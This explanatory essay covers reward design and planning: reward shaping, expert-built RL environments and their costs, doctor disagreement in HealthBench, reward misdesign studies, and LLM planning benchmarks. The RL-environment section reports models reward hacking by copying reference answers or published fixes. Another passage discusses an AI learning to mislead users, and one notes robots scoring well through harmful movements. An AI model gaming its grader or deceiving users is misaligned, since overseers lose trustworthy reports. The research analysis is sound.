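### Rewards that do the planning in advance

The corridor example shows how a reward can reduce the need for planning. The designer wants to use extra rewards to guide the learner towards square 4, but with a bonus of 0.3 for each move to the right, the learner gets more reward by going back and forth forever. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies which bonuses avoid this problem.

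The designer first chooses a function Φ (phi), called a potential, that assigns a number to each state. Whenever the learner moves from state s to state s′, it receives an additional reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ (gamma) is the discount, 0.9 in the corridor. The theorem says that this addition never changes which policy is best, no matter which potential the designer chooses.

It works because the bonuses cancel out. Suppose the learner moves from square 2 to square 3 and then to square 4. The first bonus is 0.9Φ(3) − Φ(2). The second comes one move later, so its discounted value is 0.9 × (0.9Φ(4) − Φ(3)). When the two are added, the Φ(3) terms cancel, leaving 0.81Φ(4) − Φ(2). The terms for intermediate squares cancel in the same way on longer routes, so if Φ is 0 at the goal, any route from square 2 to the goal has a total bonus of −Φ(2), even with detours. If the learner never reaches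 the goal, discounting shrinks the final term towards zero, so the total is again −Φ(2). The bonuses therefore can't make one route more attractive than another.

The bonus of 0.3 failed because the learner gained it by moving right and never lost it by moving left. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that rescaling the original reward is the only other change with this guarantee, unless the designer knows more about the problem.

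Suppose the designer uses the best achievable values from the first section as the potential, with 0 at the goal. The table gives the total reward for each move, including the 1 for reaching the goal.

| Square | Φ | Move right | Move left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.729 | 0 | −0.073 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0 | −0.154 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.171 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | −0.19 |

On square 1, for example, moving left leads to square 0 and scores 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81, or about −0.154. Moving right leads to square 2 and scores 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0. A planner that looks one move ahead will always go right, whereas with the original reward it had to look four moves ahead. If the goal were 30 moves away, it would still compare only two moves at a time, rather than more than a billion sequences.

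But the designer got those values by working backwards from the goal, which is a way of planning. The planner has little left to do because the designer has already solved the problem and stored the answer in the reward. Doing the same for chess would require the result of perfect play from every position, which nobody knows.

A rougher potential can still help. Ng and colleagues give methods for building potentials from the distance to a goal or from a series of subgoals. In the corridor, the designer could set Φ to minus the number of squares to the goal. On square 0, moving right then scores 0.9 × (−3) + 4 = 1.3, and trying to move left scores 0.9 × (−4) + 4 = 0.4. Moving right also scores higher on all the other squares. The designer only has to measure distances, which is much easier than finding the best values.

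In a maze, though, straight-line distance would lead a short-sighted planner into dead ends. The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the best, but not that a limited planner will find it. The robot arm in LeCun's cup experiment had a similar difficulty, because it first had to move away from the position where it needed to end up.

Reward and planning can therefore partly substitute for each other. A more informative reward reduces the search a system needs, and a system that searches further can manage with a less informative reward. A learned value function does the same job as a good potential, but the system works out the values itself. AlphaZero learned to estimate how likely each position was to lead to a win, so a reward at the end of the game was enough.

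### The best reward for a limited agent

A limited agent may do better with a reward that differs from its designer's goal. In the corridor, a planner that looks only two moves ahead can't see the goal from square 0, so the original reward gives it no reason to go right. A bonus of 0.3 for each move to the right, which kept a perfect planner from ever finishing, sends this planner straight to square 4.

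A planner that looks three moves ahead does worse with this bonus. On square 3, it can finish immediately and collect 1.3, or it can go left and then right twice to the goal, which is worth 0.27 + 1.053 = 1.323 after discounting. It therefore moves left. On square 2, it moves right, since that now looks like the quickest way to the goal. Back on square 3, it repeats the calculation and moves left again, so it never reaches square 4.

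Satinder Singh, who later co-wrote *Reward is enough*, studied such cases around 2010 with Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg. What they called the optimal reward problem is the task of finding the best reward for a particular agent. The designer has a goal and a set of candidate rewards, and the optimal reward is the one that leads the agent to achieve the goal best when it tries to maximise that reward. No candidate can do better than rewarding the goal itself if the agent can always find the best policy, but a different reward may do better if the agent is limited, as in the corridor.

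This fits Marblestone's account of animals. Natural selection favours animals that leave more descendants, but a squirrel can't work out how burying a particular nut will affect its number of grandchildren. It does better if burying nuts is rewarding in itself.

Byrnes makes a related criticism in *Reward Is Not Enough*, which is that *Reward is enough* doesn't clearly distinguish the rewards an animal receives during its life from its success in evolution. If the "reward" is evolutionary success, then one reward was obviously enough to produce human intelligence, because that is how it arose. But the brains that evolved this way have many inborn drives and training signals.

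The corridor also suggests that a reward suited to today's AI system may stop working when the next one plans further ahead. If so, better planning would reduce the need for reward design, but developers would also have to recheck their old rewards.

### Why a songbird needs more than one reward

A single overall reward can also train a brain poorly, because different parts of the brain need to learn different things. Byrnes gives the example of designing a bird that must learn to sing well. Its brain already has a circuit that rates how good a song sounds, and the obvious design is to give a higher reward for better songs.

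But the bird also decides how to spend its time. If its singing scores 0.2 out of 1 and looking for food is worth 0.5, it will look for food instead of practising, although a bad singer needs more practice than a good one. The designer could reverse the reward, so that practice is worth 0.8 when the song scores 0.2. Then the bird will practise, but it will also learn to sing badly, because worse songs earn more.

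Rewarding improvement doesn't solve the problem either. A bird that sings badly and improves slowly would get very little reward for practising, even though it should keep going. The designer might want to reward the bird for wanting to become a good singer, but most birds probably can't have such a complicated thought. Even if they could, their genes would have no way to specify which brain activity corresponds to it.

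The solution is to use two rewards. The part of the brain that controls the song gets a higher reward when the song sounds better. The part that chooses between practising and looking for food gets a higher reward for practising when the song sounds worse. Byrnes says birds evolved this arrangement, citing a 2011 paper by the neuroscientists Michale Fee and Jesse Goldberg.

Recordings from songbirds also show that their rewards depend on more than events in the outside world. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. According to Marblestone's essay for Asterisk, dopamine neurons respond to whether a note is closer to or further from the memorised song. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals, so it performs the song without changing it. A reward function like this needs a memory, a way to compare sounds, and information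 about who is listening.

In another of Byrnes's examples, a man called Ned wakes up on a camping trip and sees a huge spider running towards him. If the bad experience changed every part of his brain in whatever way made a repeat less likely, Ned might avoid camping in future. But he might also learn not to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, or his visual system might become worse at recognising spiders. To avoid this, the parts of the brain that build a picture of the world should learn from whether their predictions are accurate, however unpleasant the truth is.

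Byrnes thinks AI systems may need similar separations. If an AI is trying to invent a better solar panel, he would want a separate reward for clear and honest communication in the part that chooses what to say to users. With only one reward, the AI might learn to mislead people whenever that helped with the solar panel. He doesn't have a detailed design for this.

Better planning could remove some of the need for separate rewards, though. If a bird understood that practising now would help it attract a mate next spring, it could decide to practise for that reason, as a music student might. It would still need accurate feedback on its notes, but it wouldn't need a separate reward for practising while it sings badly.

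## The view that rewards must be written by human experts

Inborn rewards took hundreds of millions of years to evolve. AI companies want rewards for accounting, medicine and law much sooner, and for now they mostly pay accountants, doctors and lawyers to write them. Some people in the industry think experts will have to keep writing rewards, one field at a time, because only someone who knows a job can tell good work from bad.

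Writing the reward involves three jobs: inventing the task, deciding what counts as success, and building the grader that applies this standard to each attempt. An expert might be essential for one of these jobs and unnecessary for another.

### One spreadsheet task

In the copied spreadsheet program that Barber and Denain describe, one task is to turn raw sales records into a table of revenue by region. Suppose the records show sales of $500,000 in the north and $300,000 in the south, and a separate sheet lists $40,000 of refunds to northern customers.

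The task consists of these files and an instruction. An accountant who has built many such tables knows that refunds are often on another sheet and that the manager who wants the table won't mention them. A programmer inventing the task might leave the refunds out, and a model trained on that task wouldn't learn to look for them.

The standard, which an accountant can state in one sentence, is that refunds reduce revenue. The right answers are therefore $460,000 for the north, $300,000 for the south and $760,000 in total.

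The grader is a program that compares the model's table with a reference table. Writing it takes little knowledge of accounting, but it can still make errors. It will reject a correct table that lists the south first if it requires an identical file, and it will accept a table that counts $50,000 of northern sales as southern if it checks only the total.

Now suppose the model has to write a memo on whether to close the southern office. There is no reference memo to match. The accountant could write a rubric, with points for subtracting the refunds, estimating the cost of closing and admitting what the records don't show. But the grader still has to decide whether a particular memo estimates the cost well enough, and that takes some of the accountant's judgement.

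*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how companies divide this work. Software engineers build the simulated workplace. Experts design the tasks, write the expected solutions, specify the rewards and sometimes grade the attempts themselves. Their contracts typically last at least three months. (Patel here is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.)

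Kourabi and Patel also describe GDPval, an OpenAI test that relies on experts even more heavily. It has over 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, such as filing a tax return for a fictitious person, and OpenAI created them with experts who averaged 14 years of experience. To grade a model, experts compare its work with a human expert's and pick the better one. The graders don't need a written standard because each already has one in mind, but every new round of grading takes more of their time.

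### Prices and quality control

According to Barber and Denain's interviews from early 2026, specialised start-ups build environments, as do older data companies such as Mercor and Surge, which can staff a large project quickly. AI laboratories also have their own teams, and they sometimes work with makers of business software, who know the unusual cases in their own products best.

| Item | Typical price |
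|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| An especially complex software engineering task | $20,000, but rare |
| A copy of a simple website | about $20,000 |
| A high-quality copy of a product like Slack | about $300,000 |

The website price comes from Kourabi and Patel, and the others come from the interviews. Exclusive rights cost four or five times as much. One copied program can support hundreds of tasks, and a $300,000 copy that supports 300 tasks adds $1,000 to the cost of each. Mechanize, a start-up that sells RL environments, estimates that a lab also spends about $2,400 per task on computing for training, so training on a carelessly made $200 task can waste far more than $200.

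A task also has to be the right difficulty. If the model never solves it, the task may be hard or impossible, which a laboratory can check by having another expert try it without seeing the answer. A laboratory might also discard a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time, so experts have to keep writing new tasks as models improve.

Reward hacking is another problem. A model may search for a published solution, or read later versions of a program that already contain the fix it is supposed to write. In the spreadsheet example, it might find the reference table and copy it. Each time the builders find such a trick, they have to change the task or grader and test it again. Models had become less prone to this over the previous year, but it was still a major concern.

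Quality was a bigger problem than finding experts. One founder said that finding them "isn't that hard", but that managing them and controlling quality is. A researcher who buys such work worried about how to keep contractors motivated and how to know that they weren't getting a language model to write the tasks. Another complained about the many useless environments built on buggy copies of websites. Founders have a commercial reason to emphasise quality, because they sell it, but their customers agreed with them.

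If they are right, hiring twice as many accountants won't produce twice as many good accounting tasks unless the company can also check twice as much work, and some of that checking takes an accountant.

The business has grown since. Gold (2026), in *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, reported an analyst's estimate in February that it was worth at least $17 billion. She interviewed Alice Chiao, a doctor who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford and now works with Mercor. Chiao tests models on situations from her own career and corrects answers that are misleading, alarmist or unsafe. Mercor's experts grade answers with rubrics that they write after consulting others in their field.

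Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, about 91% of it from AI model developers, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. About two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors, which would be roughly $400 million in those six months.

In November, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, announced that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) also claims that Mercor has a network of more than five million experts. Nine months earlier, Gold had put the number working with the company in the tens of thousands, so the five million probably includes many people who have done little or no work for it.

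Foody argues that the need for experts will keep growing. He says the United States has more than 800 occupations, and a model must know both how people do a task in general and how a particular company does it. One company may deduct refunds in the month of the sale, and another in the month of the return. If every difference needs its own reward, experts will have to write rewards for each company as well as each field. But a new accountant learns a company's practices in a few weeks by reading old reports and asking colleagues, and a model that could do the same wouldn't need special training for each employer. Dwarkesh Patel has drawn a conclusion about timelines from companies' spending on this training.

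The spending is good evidence that AI companies find expert-made rewards useful, but weaker evidence that they need them, because the sums are small next to what the companies spend on computing. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. At those prices, a company might buy expert-written tasks even if they only made training somewhat more efficient.

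### Long tasks and full-time specialists

In *Sweatshop data is over*, Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025), three members of Mechanize, think that part-time contractors won't be enough. Early chatbots could learn from simple labels made by workers earning a few dollars an hour. But an environment for training a model to do the whole job of an infrastructure engineer, who keeps large computer systems running, has to test whether the model's systems survive failures, resist attacks and cope with growth. The three think building one takes full-time specialists who work on the tasks for months. They say the bottleneck to further progress is experts' tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people use without being able to state it fully.

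They also give the example of a lawyer. A simple scoring script can't measure whether a model would be a good lawyer, because that depends on whether the model can build convincing arguments, put information in context and win in court.

Their case is most persuasive for long tasks. A mistake in the revenue table can be seen as soon as the table is finished, but a poor decision at the start of a year-long software project may cause trouble only at the end. A reward that arrived after a year would give very little information about which of the thousands of decisions to repeat. An experienced engineer can often recognise a bad design in the first week. If she scores the early stages, her scores serve the same purpose as the potential in the corridor.

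Their historical evidence is less convincing. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero could only play Go, while GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could write essays, translate and program, despite using less computing power. They attribute this mainly to the training data. That seems right, but GPT-3 learned from text that people had written for other reasons, so OpenAI didn't have to hire anyone to write it. The comparison supports large and varied training data more than it supports data made by experts. The essay also describes the weaknesses of models from mid-2025, and it ends with a job advertisement from a company that sells environments.

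A month earlier, in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) had proposed a way to rely on fewer experts. They estimate that at five minutes per problem, one person would need about six years of non-stop work to solve DeepSeek-R1's mathematics problems. They expect that RL on the scale of the largest pretraining runs would need about 10,000 years' worth of tasks.

If each task took a person eight hours, that would be about 11 million tasks. At $200 to $2,000 each, they would cost between $2 billion and $22 billion, and probably more, because long tasks are harder to write and check. The upper figure is more than OpenAI's projected research computing budget for 2026.

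To avoid writing all these tasks by hand, Barnett and colleagues suggest giving a model a detailed specification and asking it to reproduce existing software. The model earns the reward if its version behaves exactly like the original. The original program, which experts wrote years ago for their own customers, then provides the standard and much of the grader. Engineers would still have to write thorough tests, and Barnett and colleagues doubt that this kind of training would teach a model high-level management, or planning outside software. So even by Mechanize's account, experts seem most necessary where there is no finished product to copy.

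### Many suitable environments or only a few

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo raised the more basic question of whether many different environments would lead a learner to general intelligence, or only rare ones. He called the first possibility the easy paths hypothesis. Under the second, which he called the hard paths hypothesis, most learners would get stuck with narrow skills. He thought people should take the hard paths hypothesis seriously.

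His main evidence was the history of games. People once expected that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess, Go or StarCraft well, but AI systems became excellent at each game without becoming good at anything else. Ngo pointed out that human evolution is weaker evidence for the other side than it looks. Our ancestors became intelligent without anyone designing their environment, but we would observe this however rare such environments were, because only intelligent beings can ask how they evolved.

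He therefore imagined giving other animals brains with as many neurons as ours, without any added weight or energy use, and letting those brains evolve for a hundred million years. He expected that most species still wouldn't do advanced mathematics or discover scientific laws. Some are too solitary for language to be much use, and others have no hands to use complex tools.

GPT-3, which had just appeared, was evidence against Ngo's view. It had acquired a wide range of abilities from predicting text, and Ngo agreed that this made the environment look less important than he had thought. Byrnes replied that GPT-3 lacked the right architecture rather than the right environment, and he still holds roughly that view of language models.

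If paths are easy, training on expert-written tasks in enough fields might produce skills that carry over to the rest, and most of the 800 occupations would never need their own rewards. If paths are hard, expertise in those occupations may not help much in building general intelligence. An accountant knows what good accounts look like, but she doesn't know which tasks would make a learner more general. A company could then automate one profession after another and still have no system that could learn a new one by itself.

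Industry offers a little evidence about how well skills carry over. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create, but that training on them doesn't transfer as well to other abilities.

### A standard made of doctors' judgements

For many health questions, the best available standard is what good doctors think of the answer. OpenAI used this approach in HealthBench, a test for AI models that it released in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 doctors wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. A developer could also use this kind of rubric as a reward in training.

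*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion has a positive or negative number of points, and the grader marks whether the answer meets it. In an invented example, a parent asks about a two-month-old baby with a fever. The rubric gives 8 points for advising urgent medical care, 4 for asking about other symptoms and −6 for recommending a medicine that is unsafe at that age. An answer that does all three gets 6 points out of a possible 12.

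That answer still gets half marks despite the dangerous advice. By contrast, *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese test, has 30 criteria for each case and gives no credit to an answer that meets too few of them. So even if doctors agree on every criterion, someone has to decide how to combine them into one number.

Doctors often disagree. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 of the doctors on whether an answer met a given criterion. Usually two doctors judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The doctors marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people ticking boxes at random at that rate would agree in about 65% of cases, so agreement in 77.5% is less impressive than it sounds. HealthBench's developers used a different measure and found that GPT-4.1, the language model that does the grading, agreed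 with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other, with agreement of 55% to 75% in both comparisons.

Choosing the doctors more carefully probably wouldn't help much. When Borgohain and Mariathas left out the votes of seven doctors with unusual marking patterns, disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Doctors mostly agreed about very good and very bad answers and split on the ones in between. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when a conversation was ambiguous or left out relevant facts, while real medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. Clearer tasks might therefore reduce disagreement, but only a little, because unclear ones explained only about 3% of the variation.

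*Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI, also compared expert criteria with published medical guidelines, using the 1,135 criteria in a related test, HealthBench Professional. It excluded 150 that weren't about medicine. Of the rest, guidelines supported about 89% and contradicted 28 criteria. That is a good result for the doctors, but a model trained on such a test would still learn some things that contradict the guidelines. Guidelines are also expert judgements, based partly on studies of which treatments work. The most direct standard would be whether patients recover, but that can take years to observe and depends on much more than the advice.

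### When reinforcement learning experts write rewards

Doctors know medicine but usually know little about how a learner will exploit a reward. Reinforcement learning researchers do understand this, and studies from before the current boom tested how well they write rewards by hand.

For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues recruited 30 people from four American research universities. Most were doctoral students, and all had done RL research or passed a course that covered RL in depth. They had an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal was to spend as little time hungry as possible, but it couldn't eat while thirsty, and it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on every step.

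The participants only had to choose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise would have been correct, and the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97% of the participants added rewards for other things, and 53% submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least some layouts of the grid.

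One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. Although this ranking looks sensible, the best policy is to stay by the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 per step, because an agent that leaves may become thirsty on the way to the food and lose a point on every step. The bonus that kept the corridor learner going back and forth was the same kind of mistake. Of the 30 participants, 83% judged each situation separately in this way, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time.

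Many also discarded good rewards. Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easier layouts, 15 had earlier tried one that did much better than their submission with one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well a learner did with them, then changed the discount from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The two rankings had almost nothing in common. This supports the idea that the best reward depends on the learner, and means that an expert can't judge a reward just by reading it.

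The participants were mostly students with an hour to work on one toy problem, so professionals might do better. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 published papers that used RL for self-driving cars, most from leading conferences and journals. They found that 13 rewarded the car for following rules of thumb. One penalised changing lanes, for example, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Most of the reward functions also failed simple checks of whether they ranked drives as people would and whether they allowed too much risk.

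Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, give an example that shows how easily a reward can favour too much risk. A car gets 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. If it crashes on one drive in ten, its average reward for driving is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward favours driving over staying parked. For the reward to favour driving only when the car crashes less than once in a million drives, the crash penalty would have to be about 10 million. Choosing that number requires deciding how much danger the public should accept, and neither RL researchers nor car engineers have any special authority to decide that.

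Muslimani and colleagues therefore separate the domain expert, who knows what good behaviour looks like, from the RL practitioner, who writes the reward. The domain expert compares pairs of attempts and says which is better. A score from −1 to 1 then measures how closely the reward's rankings match hers. If they match on 12 of 15 pairs and are reversed on the other 3, the score is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6. In a study of 11 practitioners choosing between ready-made rewards, seeing this score increased their success rate by 41%.

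In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners with advanced degrees set eight numbers in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. The rewards from the six who saw the score led to successful landings 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the five who didn't. The reported spread in the second group implies that one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. Both groups found the work laborious and adjusted their numbers more than 40 times on average.

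Language models can now do some of the work of writing rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) reports that rewards written by language models typically do far better than those written by people, although some simulated robots trained with these rewards earned high scores by moving in unnatural or even harmful ways.

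## Whether planning still lags

When LeCun called hierarchical planning a largely unsolved problem in 2022, language models often failed to stack three toy blocks in the right order. They have improved so much since then that the older evidence for a planning bottleneck is of little use. Formal puzzles are a good source of newer evidence because a short program can check every step of a plan, which avoids disputes about whether the grading was fair.

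### Stacking blocks

In Blocksworld, a robot hand rearranges blocks on a table. It holds one block at a time and can only lift a block that has nothing on top. It has four actions: picking up a block from the table, putting one down, taking one off another block ("unstack") and placing one on another block ("stack").

Suppose block C sits on block A, block B stands alone, and the goal is to have A on B. The shortest plan is to unstack C from A, put C down, pick up A and stack it on B. A plan that starts by picking up A is invalid because C is on top of it.

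Researchers can disguise the puzzle by changing the names. "Unstack C from A" might become "zorp k4 m9", with the rules rewritten to match. This doesn't affect a classical planner, which uses only the rules, but a language model can no longer rely on text about stacking things in its training data.

*PlanBench* (2022) turned such puzzles into a standard test for language models. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), two early models, GPT-3 and the open model BLOOM, solved none of the five-block problems.

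*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) tested newer models on 600 problems with three to five blocks. The best ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of them, but ordinary models all solved less than 5% of the disguised versions. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 97.8% of the normal problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. It solved 37.3% when the names were random strings.

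That was a big improvement, but o1-preview was still a poor planner by classical standards. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved every problem in about a tenth of a second each, while o1-preview took 40 seconds or more. On 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps, o1-preview's success rate fell to 24%. Valmeekam and colleagues also gave it 100 problems with impossible goals. It recognised 27 of them as impossible, but for 54 it wrote complete plans that couldn't work.

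### Frontier models against classical planners

Later models have closed most of this gap. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compares language models with classical planners on 360 new tasks in eight kinds of puzzle, and now includes results for newer models. Some of the Blocksworld tasks have hundreds of blocks and need more than 1,000 steps. The language models had to write out their plans without any tools, and the classical planners had 30 minutes per task.

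| System | Tasks solved, normal names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

Earlier studies usually compared language models with the planner LAMA. Another planner, Scorpion Maidu, won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. GPT-5 roughly matched LAMA, and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat both planners on the normal tasks.

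Gemini 3.1 Pro may have used strategies it had read about, since its written reasoning shows that it often recognised a disguised puzzle from its structure. But it never recognised four of the eight kinds, and it still solved 134 disguised tasks of those kinds, compared with 141 normal ones. Most of its ability therefore doesn't seem to depend on familiar names. Other models still depend on them more. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) found that renaming everything in Blocksworld reduced a language model's success rate from 67.5% to 40%.

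The totals also hide large differences between puzzles. In one about making children's snacks, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 tasks and LAMA solved 18. In Rovers, which involves coordinating several vehicles, Gemini solved 16 and LAMA solved 34. A valid plan of any length counted as a success, and the language models used far more computing power.

Some of the models' success comes from knowing a good method rather than searching. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, a model from their own company, Google DeepMind. The model had to build a tower out of target blocks that were buried in other towers. Removing a covering block takes two actions, and so does adding a target to the new tower. Suppose there are three targets, covered by two, zero and three blocks, and the lowest target is already in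 place on the table. The shortest plan takes ten actions to remove the five covering blocks and four to add the other two targets, for a total of 14.

LAMA failed or found increasingly wasteful plans once there were more than about 25 targets, while Gemini found the shortest plan for some problems with more than 100. But anyone who knows to clear the covering blocks first and then build from the bottom can solve these problems without search. LAMA has to work on every kind of puzzle and doesn't have that method built in. Gemini's real advantage here resembles how people get around the worst-case complexity of planning, but it doesn't mean that Gemini searches better than LAMA.

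Gemini was also unreliable. It solved about 58% of the problems in this set but found the shortest possible plan for only 21%. When Bohnet and colleagues put two targets in each tower, so that the simple method no longer gave the shortest plan, Gemini solved about as many problems but found the shortest plan for 10%.

### Impossible goals and careless actions

A good planner should also notice when a goal is impossible. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that this depends on a separate ability. The study tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters on eight kinds of questions about planning puzzles and analysed which kinds the models tended to get right together.

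Two abilities explained the results best. The first is checking individual steps, such as whether the hand can lift A now and what the table will look like afterwards. The second is reasoning about all possible sequences of actions, such as whether any of them leads to a certain arrangement, or what every successful plan must do at some point. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but made little difference to the second. Being good at one didn't make up for being bad at the other.

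The largest commercial models may be better at this, but the weakness would explain how a model can write long plans correctly and still waste effort on a goal it can't reach.

Carrying out a plan causes further problems. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) compared models that wrote a complete plan in advance with agents that acted one step at a time. Acting step by step should never be harder, because an agent can read the task, write the whole plan and then follow it. But the best system that planned in advance solved 78% of the solvable tasks, while no step-by-step agent solved more than 40%.

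The agents mostly acted without checking the current state, and an attempt ended as soon as they tried something impossible. They were older models, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so the numbers are probably out of date. But the same models did better when they planned on paper, which suggests they lacked good habits more than the ability to plan. A fairly simple reward for checking before acting might have helped.

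### What R1-Zero learned from its reward

The best evidence that a simple reward can produce planning is still DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which learned to reason at length from a reward for correct answers and layout alone. (*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives its final AIME score as 71.0% rather than 77.9%, so readers may find either number.)

The model clearly benefited from more room to reason. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens after about 8,200 training steps, and the model's scores and the length of its answers both jumped.

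Corrêa and colleagues think something similar probably explains the rise from 20 tasks for GPT-4.1 to 205 for GPT-5, because OpenAI trained GPT-5 specifically for problems that require reasoning. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward.

But did RL teach these models to plan, or did it make them use an ability they already had? *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem, say 128, and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded.

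For example, suppose a model solves each of two problems on 5% of its attempts. After RL, it solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average score with one attempt per problem rises from 5% to 45%. But with 128 attempts per problem, the original model has a 99.9% chance of solving each one, while the trained model solves only the first.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had many. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter model given 128 attempts at each problem solved about 9% more of the problems before RL than after it.

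Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the original model's reasoning on 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. So RL seems to have made good reasoning more common without adding much that was new.

A different kind of training can add more. As the first section explained, a model learns nothing from a problem through RL if every attempt fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they gave the model a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of these problems, then continued RL on problems of suitable difficulty.

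With 256 attempts per problem, the resulting models solved 9.8 percentage points more problems than the original models, on average, while models trained with ordinary RL solved 0.5 points fewer. This shows that training that includes RL can extend the range of problems a model can solve. However, the teacher supplied some of the new ideas, so the result doesn't show that a simple reward is enough on its own. Cai and colleagues also cite more optimistic studies, including one in which longer and carefully controlled RL extended the range of problems a model could solve.

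These experiments used fairly small models and mostly tested mathematics. They suggest that a simple reward works best when pretraining has already taught the model most of the skills it needs. If so, such a reward may work less well in a profession where people rarely write down how they make decisions.

For an agent, making an existing ability reliable can matter as much as adding a new one. Suppose a task has ten steps and the agent can't tell when it has made a mistake. If it gets each step right 5% of the time, it will complete the task about once in ten trillion attempts. At 90% per step, it will succeed about one time in three. Sampling the less reliable model 128 times at each step would help little unless something could pick out the correct attempt.

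### Planning from pictures

Formal puzzles give the model a complete written description of the world. A robot or a computer agent may have to work from images, and models do much worse at that.

*MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on spatial problems. In some, the model has to recognise something in a picture, such as whether a loop of rope is really knotted. In the planning puzzles, it has to act, for example by rotating pipes until they all connect or moving plugs until their ropes no longer cross.

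| Model | Recognition and prediction | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.5% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.3% | 19.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 19.9% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.2% | 4.2% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which beat the classical planners on written puzzles, solved only about one in 24 of these picture-based tasks. In a sample of its planning failures, Ge and colleagues blamed 41% mainly on a poor choice of action, 24% on misreading the picture and 21% on wrongly predicting what would happen.

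All 13 models scored lower on planning than on recognition, but the two sets used different tasks, so planning might not be harder in itself. On the easier half of the benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scored higher on planning (81.9%) than on recognition (76.3%). People scored 99.9% and 94.2%, respectively. Astra's overall average implies that it solved only about 18% of the harder planning puzzles, so difficulty seems to grow quickly as puzzles get larger or more complicated.

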